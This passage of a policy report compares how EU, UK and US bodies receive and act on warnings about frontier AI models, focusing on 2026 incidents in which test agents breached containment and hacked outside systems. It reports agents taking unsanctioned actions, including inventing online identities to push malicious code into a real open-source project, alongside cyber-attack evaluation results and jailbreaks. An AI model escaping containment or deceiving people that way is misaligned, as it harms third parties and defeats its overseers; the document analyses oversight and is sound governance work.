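| Recipients | More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Subject | Safety, security and how the companies train their models | Breaches of containment and what the companies changed afterwards |
| Panel's part | None on record | Contributed questions |

MLex reported the number of companies and called the August requests the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. They were a general check on whether providers had met obligations that had applied for a year. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and reducing such risks. Virkkunen told the panel on 9 October that one topic of the requests was security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026,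 *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The August requests already touched on containment as a general practice.

The European Commission says that in its autumn requests it asked the two companies about all instances in which models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed in their risk assessment and security as a result. According to a Rapporteur article that Uuk summarises, in November it also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

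It isn't clear when the first of these went out. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the hacks. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews article, the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Also on 14 October, Virkkunen gave a speech in Dublin about requests for information, but the topics listed were security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, which match the August requests. Faisal says the AI Office sent the incident requests on 14 October, but that is probably just the date of the speech.

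According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the requests were sent in October, without naming a day. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So four months after its powers began, the Commission had not gone beyond requesting information under Article 91 in these cases.

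The August requests came three weeks after the powers began, which is quick for a regulator. The questions about the incidents took longer. The panel held its special meeting ten weeks after Anthropic's announcement and contributed its questions only after that.

News coverage may overstate how much formal proceedings would change. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model or ask for measures before opening proceedings. It opens them to prepare a possible fine, so it would mainly be telling the company that it is considering one.

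The Commission has no deadline for taking that step, but a limitation period requires it to impose any fine within five years of the conduct. Each request for information, which the provider must answer by a deadline the Commission sets, restarts the five years. For an infringement that ended in July 2026, a request in October 2026 would extend the period to October 2031. Further requests could extend it to July 2036 at the latest, or longer if the case went to court.

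### Whether the Act covers models under test

If the Commission opens cases, OpenAI and Anthropic will probably argue that the Act doesn't apply to the two incidents. Both occurred during tests, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers raised this objection in October.

The wording of the Act gives the companies a fairly strong case. Article 2(8) supports them, and so does the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On a literal reading, none of the rules for general-purpose models apply to an unreleased model, whatever it does.

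The companies could also argue that if a test that goes wrong can lead to a fine of 3 per cent of turnover, a company may run fewer tests or be less willing to disclose the results. Testing whether a model can hack is one of the main ways to find out that it is dangerous. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its own records, and regulators would presumably like other companies to do the same.

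According to Faisal, Commission officials believe the exemption no longer protects the company once an agent has an impact outside the laboratory, for example on Hugging Face's users in the EU. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Act also partly supports this view. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if everything a company did before release were exempt. A second argument is that Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, and an agent on the open internet is in the real world. This argument seems weaker, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither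 company intended its agents to leave the test environment. The exception was probably written for planned trials, such as driving an experimental car on public roads.

The exemption applies only before a model is placed on the market, so it wouldn't cover a test of a model that customers in the EU could already use. Faisal says Anthropic's incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal test model, and describes only the test model as unreleased. If Opus 4.7 or Mythos 5 was on the EU market when Anthropic tested it, the Commission could bring a case about that model without settling what the exemption means.

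The dates could also cause difficulty, because both incidents happened before the Commission gained the power to fine providers on 2 August. The duties had applied for a year, but a company might argue that the EU can't impose a penalty that wasn't available at the time. The Commission would have an easier case if it found that poor risk assessment had continued after 2 August, or that a company had given misleading answers in the autumn.

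The exemption is less of an obstacle to asking questions. The Commission can hardly tell whether a test is exempt until it knows which model the company was testing and when that model went on the market. Both companies replied, so they seem to have accepted this, or at least chosen not to contest it.

This dispute matters for warnings in general because a warning is most useful before release, when a company can still fix a model or decide not to sell it. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release. If the lawyers' reading is right, however, the Commission might have no lawful way to act on an alert about an unreleased model. It would also be unable to impose interim measures, however urgent the danger, because those require an apparent infringement.

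### Whether the AI Office can enforce the rules

The AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures in mid-2026 in the reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The figure for the safety unit is slightly higher than the 36 in Stan's earlier article on the start of enforcement, but the two may count different groups.

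The safety unit's forty people are not many for this work. The August requests alone went to more than 30 companies, so even if the whole unit only read the replies, it would have little more than one person per company. An evaluation would take far more effort. The right to the same access as a provider's employees is useful only if the Commission has staff who know how to use that access.

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing and evaluation. Fortune reported in July that the EU was expanding the office.

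Some critics doubt that the Commission will use its powers fully. In November, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Uuk reports that they want the Commission to follow up its information requests with the full range of steps, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify these claims, such as how much computing a company used or how its model performed in tests.

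AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) summarises the EU's position that the Act is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of massive fines or even bans. In Dublin, Virkkunen said the Commission would "stand ready to take all necessary steps" to make companies follow the Act.

This only partly answers the critics. The open letter is mostly about whether the Commission will use its powers and whether it can check what companies say, and a larger fine would help with neither. The powers themselves are strong on paper, apart from the doubt about models under test, and a regulator that can order a model off the market hardly needs stronger ones.

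The Act is also weak on escalation, because its measures become stronger from one article to the next but it does not specify when the Commission must move to a stronger one. If a company's answers are unsatisfactory, the AI Office may evaluate the model, ask more questions or do nothing more. In autumn 2026 it asked more questions. That was reasonable while the facts were unclear, but taking no further action would be harder to defend if the replies showed a serious failure.

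### What the panel added by advising

As far as is publicly known, the panel responded to the incidents only by contributing questions to the AI Office's requests for information. This was probably a better way to get facts from the companies than an alert, which places duties on the AI Office but none on the provider. A provider must answer a request for information and can be fined if its answer is false or incomplete. The panel can't send such a request itself, but its members got their questions to the two companies through the AI Office. They also didn't need the 31 votes that an alert requires.

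It is harder to judge how much the panel's questions improved the requests, because the Commission hasn't said which questions came from the panel. Asking about every breach of containment was clearly valuable, since a company asked only about the known incidents could have left out others. But the AI Office might have thought of that without help, because it had been asking providers about containment since August and has cybersecurity specialists on its staff.

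One thing the panel gave up by not sending an alert was the deadline, which could have forced a decision about the incidents as early as August. The panel's questions followed only after 9 October.

The other was a formal judgment by the experts, since an alert would have required a majority of them to agree that a particular model posed a concrete risk to the EU and to set out their reasons. The panel can give advice in the form of questions without such agreement. If the Commission takes no further action against OpenAI or Anthropic, outsiders won't know whether the panel thought that was right, and the AI Office won't have overruled the panel.

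The panel could still send an alert after the companies' replies have been assessed. It would then have better evidence, if its members are allowed to see the replies, and the AI Office would have to decide whether to take a further step such as an evaluation. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation. The Board next meets in early March 2027, according to Uuk, but the AI Office could presumably consult it in writing before then.

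## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's arrangement is almost the reverse of the EU's. The AI Security Institute often tests advanced models before their release, but it has no legal power over the companies that make them. According to its official page, its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It also works on ways to reduce those risks. By April 2026 it had tested more than 30 models, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

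### Where it sits in government

The institute began within the science and technology department. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work. The UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* explains that the institute would leave bias and freedom of speech to others and concentrate on the most serious risks. Computer Weekly reported that it would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). These partners can use the institute's findings to protect British networks, but they can't order an AI company to change its model.

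In July 2026 Andy Burnham's new government broke up the science and technology department. Responsibility for the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, specifically to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The same office houses an AI Taskforce, which runs the government's AI strategy and is mainly meant to promote growth and improve public services. According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the Taskforce's chair, Lord Vallance, reports to the prime minister, while the Taskforce itself reports to the cabinet secretary and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who attends Cabinet. The announcement is less clear about whom the institute reports to, and gives only its move to the new office.

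The institute's own budget is hard to separate from other spending. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the latest Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million in the last Spending Review. The document doesn't give the institute's share.

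### How it tested Mythos

The institute evaluates a model only after the developer consents. In July 2026 Narayan told MPs that the institute had evaluated all the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it saw them well before release (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). The terms on which Anthropic gave access to its Mythos models don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell how much notice the institute got or what Anthropic could ask it to leave out.

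Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The simpler kind is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level challenges. No model could complete any of these before April 2025.

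A real attack takes many such steps in a row, so the institute also built simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. It gave each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt:

- Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It was the first model to finish.
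- Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16 steps on average.

Mythos Preview did not complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment.

The institute concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had gained access. It was cautious about claiming more, because the test ranges had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. However, the model was still improving as it approached the token limit, so an attacker with more money might get better results than the testers did.

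A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The improvement on "The Last Ones" could be due to chance, since two equally good versions would differ by at least that much more than a third of the time. The "Cooling Tower" result is more informative because no model had finished it before.

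The institute has also had trouble containing the agents it tests. In late July it ran 122 cyber tests with internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards, to measure the models' maximum capabilities. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 involving Mythos 5 and two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real open-source project. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm. The tests took place days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, so the risk of an agent reaching real systems was already known.

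### Who receives the findings, and what changes

The institute's findings go to developers, national security agencies and the public. If the system works as intended, the developer gets them first, or at least early enough to change its safeguards. Narayan told MPs that the institute also shares its understanding of the models with the national security agencies and the NCSC so that they can protect critical infrastructure. The public gets only some of the findings. For Mythos Preview, a blog post gave the results and fairly basic advice for organisations, such as installing security updates and controlling access. Developers also report some of the institute's results in the safety documents they publish with a model.

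A developer can fix a weakness the institute finds, or release the model anyway. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described weaknesses in their safeguards that the institute had found and that they had then fixed. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports that the institute's testers once needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, but needed several hours for a later generation of models. The institute's reports presumably account for some of this improvement, but companies also have their own testers and their own reasons to fix such problems. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable in some way.

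Late access seems to be a more common problem than refusal. In July, Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, told Narayan that the institute had been unable to verify whether the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective, and that it had only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing period had been shortened. Narayan disputed that the institute had failed to evaluate the models and offered to send the committee more detail. Both claims can be true, because the institute can run a fairly full set of tests on a model and still not know whether the version customers get is safe if the company changes the safeguards in the last days before release.

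The companies Narayan named are the ones that cooperate. He didn't claim the same access to models from xAI or Chinese developers. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that in May the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out in the Commons that the institute's testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. It isn't clear whether the institute ever tested Grok for this, and it would have had no power to stop Grok from producing them.

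### What British law provides

In December 2026 Britain still has no law specifically on the safety of the most advanced models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the British system. Several of them concern what the institute or a minister can do with a warning:

- The institute can't demand access to a model. A developer may refuse, or offer it too late for a full test.
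- Neither the institute nor a minister has a specific power to delay or halt the release of a dangerous model. When Maynard said that Britain couldn't stop models from going out, Narayan agreed: "We cannot stop those models".
- The institute can suggest a fix but can't require one.
- Developers have no general duty to report incidents to the institute.

No law requires a minister to respond to a finding, either. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked what the government could do if the institute judged that a model posed a serious risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Narayan answered that AI should be regulated at the point of use and pointed to existing laws for particular sectors, according to Parallel Parliament. Such laws can work well for an AI tool in a hospital or a bank, but they are much less suited to a model that is dangerous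 as soon as anyone can download it.

On the five-degree scale, the institute's warnings are therefore at the first degree for both the developer and the government. A parliamentary committee's report has more force, because the government is expected to answer it within two months. MPs can most reliably find out what a minister made of the institute's findings by asking in a hearing. Maynard did this with *AI Scenarios 2030*, a government report to which the institute contributed. The report warned of "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. Narayan called that outcome improbable but said he took it very seriously because the impact would be so high.

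Parliament can also struggle to reach the institute. In September Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Byrne wrote in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that the institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away. The institute did give evidence on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

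### The case for a voluntary institute

Narayan's main argument in July was that the voluntary system already gets results. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had pre-release access to models because a law required it. Britain had such access, which he credited to the institute's technical ability. According to Westminster Brief, a minister in the Lords made the same argument in June, saying that developers respect the institute and that this "is why it has early access".

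Trust probably helps. A company that shows a weakness to a testing body gets free expert help and faces little risk of punishment. If that body could fine the company or block a release, the company's lawyers would want to review every exchange, and the company might tell its engineers to answer only the questions they were asked. A voluntary arrangement can also start as soon as both sides agree, without a formal demand or an appeal.

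Britain's bargaining position is also fairly weak. The leading companies are mostly American and train their models abroad. If Parliament passed a demanding law, these companies could delay releases in Britain or stop offering early access beyond what the law required. Narayan also argued that Britain can't stop capable Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so it needs to make its own systems more resilient whatever it does about American models.

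The argument from other countries' practice is now weaker because the EU's power to demand access to models took effect less than a month after Narayan spoke. Narayan can no longer say that only the United States might require access. However, the EU's power may not cover unreleased models, so Britain may still see more in practice.

### The case for legal powers

The business committee praises the institute's work but says that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Voluntary cooperation is least dependable when a finding would be expensive for the company, because a developer that is behind schedule or suspects that its model is dangerous has reasons to shorten the test.

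A tester that depends on companies' goodwill may also soften its findings. There is no evidence that the institute has done this to keep its access, but outsiders would struggle to notice if it had. Companies can also influence what outside evaluators publish. Byrne told Burnham in November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

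British access also depends on American policy. Byrne said in July that the United States had delayed Britain's access to certain advanced models in the preceding weeks. That month the Commons science committee warned that Britain might not be able to rely even on its allies for access, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). A British statute wouldn't fully solve this, since an American company has to obey its own government first. But the statute could make access a condition of selling in Britain, which would give the company a reason to lobby the American government to allow it.

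The dispute is partly about who should hold the powers. Keeping testers apart from regulators is a good reason not to turn the institute into a regulator, but a separate body could receive its findings and decide whether to order a delay. Companies would trust the institute somewhat less, knowing where its reports might end up, but it could keep working with their engineers much as it does now. A narrower law could guarantee only access and enough time for testing, and leave the decision on release with the company. This would fix the problem Maynard raised, but the government still couldn't order a delay if a test went badly.

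### The call for an AI bill

On 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for new legislation in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee, which has members from both Houses, was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress. It found that many regulators deal with parts of AI but no single body coordinates them, and that developers can too easily pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. Its chair, Alex Sobel, wanted a single AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to the committee's announcement.

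Such a regulator could also become the recipient that the institute's warnings lack, but only if the bill covered dangerous capabilities as well as harm to individuals. The business committee's November report addresses this problem more directly. It recommends that the government close all ten gaps and combine several approaches, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that, a week before the human rights report, speakers at an event in Parliament also called for licences for advanced AI and for the institute to have a basis in law.

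The government has neither ruled out legislation nor committed to it. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face hack. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she requested a reply by 18 September.

The government does intend to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. This would help the authorities learn that an AI agent had broken into a hospital's network, but it would not by itself give anyone the power to hold back the model.

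### The Manchester Compact and the Cabinet committee

On 29 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter. They wrote that they were highly uncertain but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They also wrote that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

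The letter was very effective as a warning. Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day and published it that afternoon. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But he did all this by choice. He had already said in September that AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain chaired the G20 in 2027, so he was looking for a reason to speak. A letter about one company's model, sent in a week when the prime minister was busy with something else, might have been received very differently.

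Burnham's response is mostly international. He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles:

1. People can control AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

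The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. A reasonable argument for this order is that the companies are abroad and could avoid a British rule more easily than one shared by the United States and the EU. But G20 agreements are usually political promises, and the members include countries that disagree sharply about AI. If Britain waits for all of them, the institute could spend 2027 without any of the powers the business committee wants. The second and third principles resemble two of that committee's ten gaps, so Britain could legislate on them now with little risk of contradicting the Compact.

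Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This doesn't yet make anyone responsible for responding to the institute's warnings. The committee's stated purpose is only to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely, and the announcement includes no requirement to consider the institute's findings, no deadline and no provision for recording the committee's decisions. Several others could also claim the task, including Narayan, the cabinet secretary and the Taskforce. The Valencia flood showed how much harm unclear responsibility can do when there are only hours to act.

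The committee could fairly easily be made responsible for responding to the institute's warnings. Its terms of reference could say that any serious warning goes to the chair, who must decide what to do within, say, three days and tell Parliament the reasons once it is safe to do so. In June a peer who had served on COBRA, the government's emergency committee, discussed a similar body for AI that would anticipate problems, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Even with these terms, the committee would have few options. It could ask a company to wait, warn the public or strengthen Britain's own defences, but without new legislation it would have no specific power to hold back a model.

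### Other countries' institutes

Britain also belongs to an international network of AI institutes and similar bodies, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members include the United States, Japan and the EU, and they mostly compare testing methods and run joint tests. The network seems to have no agreed procedure for passing on an urgent warning, with named contacts and a deadline for replying. If the British institute found a serious danger, its staff would presumably call their colleagues abroad, if the terms of their access to the model let them share the finding. Publishing the finding might work better, because members of the EU's scientific panel could base a qualified alert on one of the institute's blog posts. The AI Office would then have to decide whether to act, whereas British ministers have no such obligation.

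## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the closest counterpart to Britain's institute. It tests advanced models but can't block their release. Most of the companies developing these models are American, so the US government has more ways to pressure them than the British government does. It used several in 2026, but mostly through offices other than the centre, and no law requires those offices to base their decisions on the centre's findings.

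### From safety institute to "super intelligence"

The Biden administration announced the centre as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, in the week of the Bletchley summit. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that works on measurement and technical standards. NIST isn't a regulator, so companies mostly follow its standards because they are useful, or because a contract or another agency requires them to.

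In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* noted. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research. CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and test models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It was also to assess foreign models and oppose foreign rules that would burden American companies. This last task is in some tension with the testing, because a foreign regulator such as the EU's AI Office could use a finding that an American model is dangerous.

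The centre changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The reason is probably an executive order of 29 September that directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The administration can rename the centre easily because no statute establishes it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft bill that would establish it in law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. Without such a law, a secretary who disliked the centre's findings could presumably reorganise or close it. Its leadership has also been unstable. Chris Fall resigned as director in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet,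 *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack the same month.

### Agreements with developers

The institute signed its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, so that it could test them and suggest improvements. As in Britain, the arrangement is voluntary.

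The White House has paid much closer attention to AI releases since April 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos, which came after the administration had spent months dismissing concerns about national security risks from AI. In August, the White House invited AI companies to review a new safety framework (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026).

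By December the companies seem to have needed something close to permission to release models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. A need for permission would also help explain how the United States could delay Britain's access to certain models in July, as Liam Byrne said it had.

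An informal review of this kind can work faster than a statute, but it is hard for outsiders to check. In September a coalition of organisations asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, the most advanced ones. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed the framework to write good law and that the public had to be able to oversee the government's reviews. If officials let a model through despite a bad test result, they don't have to explain why publicly. A company whose model they held back would have trouble contesting the decision without a published rule to appeal to.

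Under the public rules, the centre's warnings are therefore at the first degree of the five-degree scale. Neither the developer nor the Commerce Secretary has to respond to them. The unpublished framework could require more of officials, but any such duty would be weak because outsiders can't see it.

### An evaluation: DualChem

On 28 October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, a standardised test for comparing models. It was the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the centre. The two had announced the partnership in February 2025, under a joint research agreement, and the government chose to start with chemistry.

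DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and chemical synthesis. Experts curated them, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. Older benchmarks mostly contain openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse. DualChem's questions are ambiguous because they might come from a chemist with a good reason to ask or from somebody who wants to make a weapon. Scale has kept the questions private so that developers can't train their models on them.

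Scale tested roughly 30 advanced models, and FedScoop reports three main results:

- The models were generally right about half the time, and the best reached roughly 67 per cent, or about 400 of the 600 questions.
- Their ratings of how dangerous a question was often differed significantly from the experts' ratings.
- When a model did recognise that a question might serve a harmful purpose, it still answered in most cases.

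The accuracy figures are mildly reassuring, since a novice who relied on these models would often get a wrong answer and might not notice. Answering a dual-use question isn't necessarily a failure either, because most people who ask one are probably harmless. More worryingly, the models didn't refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, said the team had expected them to. This result suggests that the models' safeguards respond to something other than the danger of the question, such as its wording.

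As far as is publicly known, no official has restricted a model or demanded a change because of these results. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government had to analyse the report and make the policy decisions. DualChem gives officials a better tool for this, but it sets no score at which they must act.

The partnership also has a possible conflict of interest. Meta, which develops advanced models, bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale in June 2025. Nothing suggests that this affected DualChem, but a government that relies on companies to build its tests has to watch for such ties.

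### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, made the strongest known legal demand by an American agency after the summer's incidents. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The investigation had begun that summer, and the agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

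A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw such a demand but can't ignore it, because the agency can have a court enforce it. This is the fifth degree of binding force for the company. The centre has no comparable power, so it sees only what a developer agrees to show it.

The FTC isn't a warning body, and the law it enforces, which forbids "unfair or deceptive" practices, wasn't written for dangerous AI. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to their choices, so the FTC could act against a company that advertised its safeguards as better than they were. A company that says little about safety gives the agency less to examine. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. If an AI agent broke into a server, the people whose data was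 on it could hardly have avoided the injury, but the FTC would still have to show that the injury was substantial.

The FTC's remedies also come late. For a first violation, the agency usually obtains an order requiring the company to change its conduct, and it can seek fines if the company later breaks the order. This can improve a company's behaviour over several years, but it is much less useful against a model that is about to be released and hasn't yet hurt or misled anybody, which is when the centre's tests are most valuable.

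### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Elon Musk signed for SpaceX as the head of xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop advanced models, did not sign.

The two-page text calls for four layers of control, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

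1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company deals with the problems.

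The wording about hacking evidently refers to the summer's incidents. By then Anthropic had reported a fourth case of its models entering outside systems, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own.

The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and the White House published them that evening, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

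| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

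A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*), and Mascellino reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House could criticise a late company, which might matter to customers or investors, but no official would have to act.

A company would take a greater risk by falsely claiming that its controls were in place than by admitting a delay, because the FTC might treat the false claim as deception. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, is a vice-chair of the task force, so the agency would at least know about the promises. But the case would depend on whether the claim had misled consumers, and few people choose a chatbot based on who audits it.

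A company could also meet every date without making its models much safer. The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. It leaves the companies to develop standards together at regular meetings, so they will have a large say in what "minimum" means. The last item in the table is only an aim. Still, a dated list is better than an undated one, because in January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is.

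Finding auditors whom everyone trusts may be difficult. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. Many people with the right skills have such ties or have worked for AI companies, so excluding both groups would leave few candidates.

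The accord gives the centre no evident role. An auditor who found a serious danger would report it to the company's board committee, and the accord doesn't appear to require anyone to tell the government. The task force seems the natural body to handle such a warning. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). But the auditors' findings have no set route to it. The companies could fairly easily agree to send the centre a copy of any serious finding, and the centre's staff could then test whether the company's fix had worked.

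### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals that would connect testing with power. As of early December 2026, none is law:

- Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised the FRONTIER Act. She and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original on 23 July, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte is not formally on the new version.
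- Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, has introduced the MONITOR Act.
- Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have published the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft.

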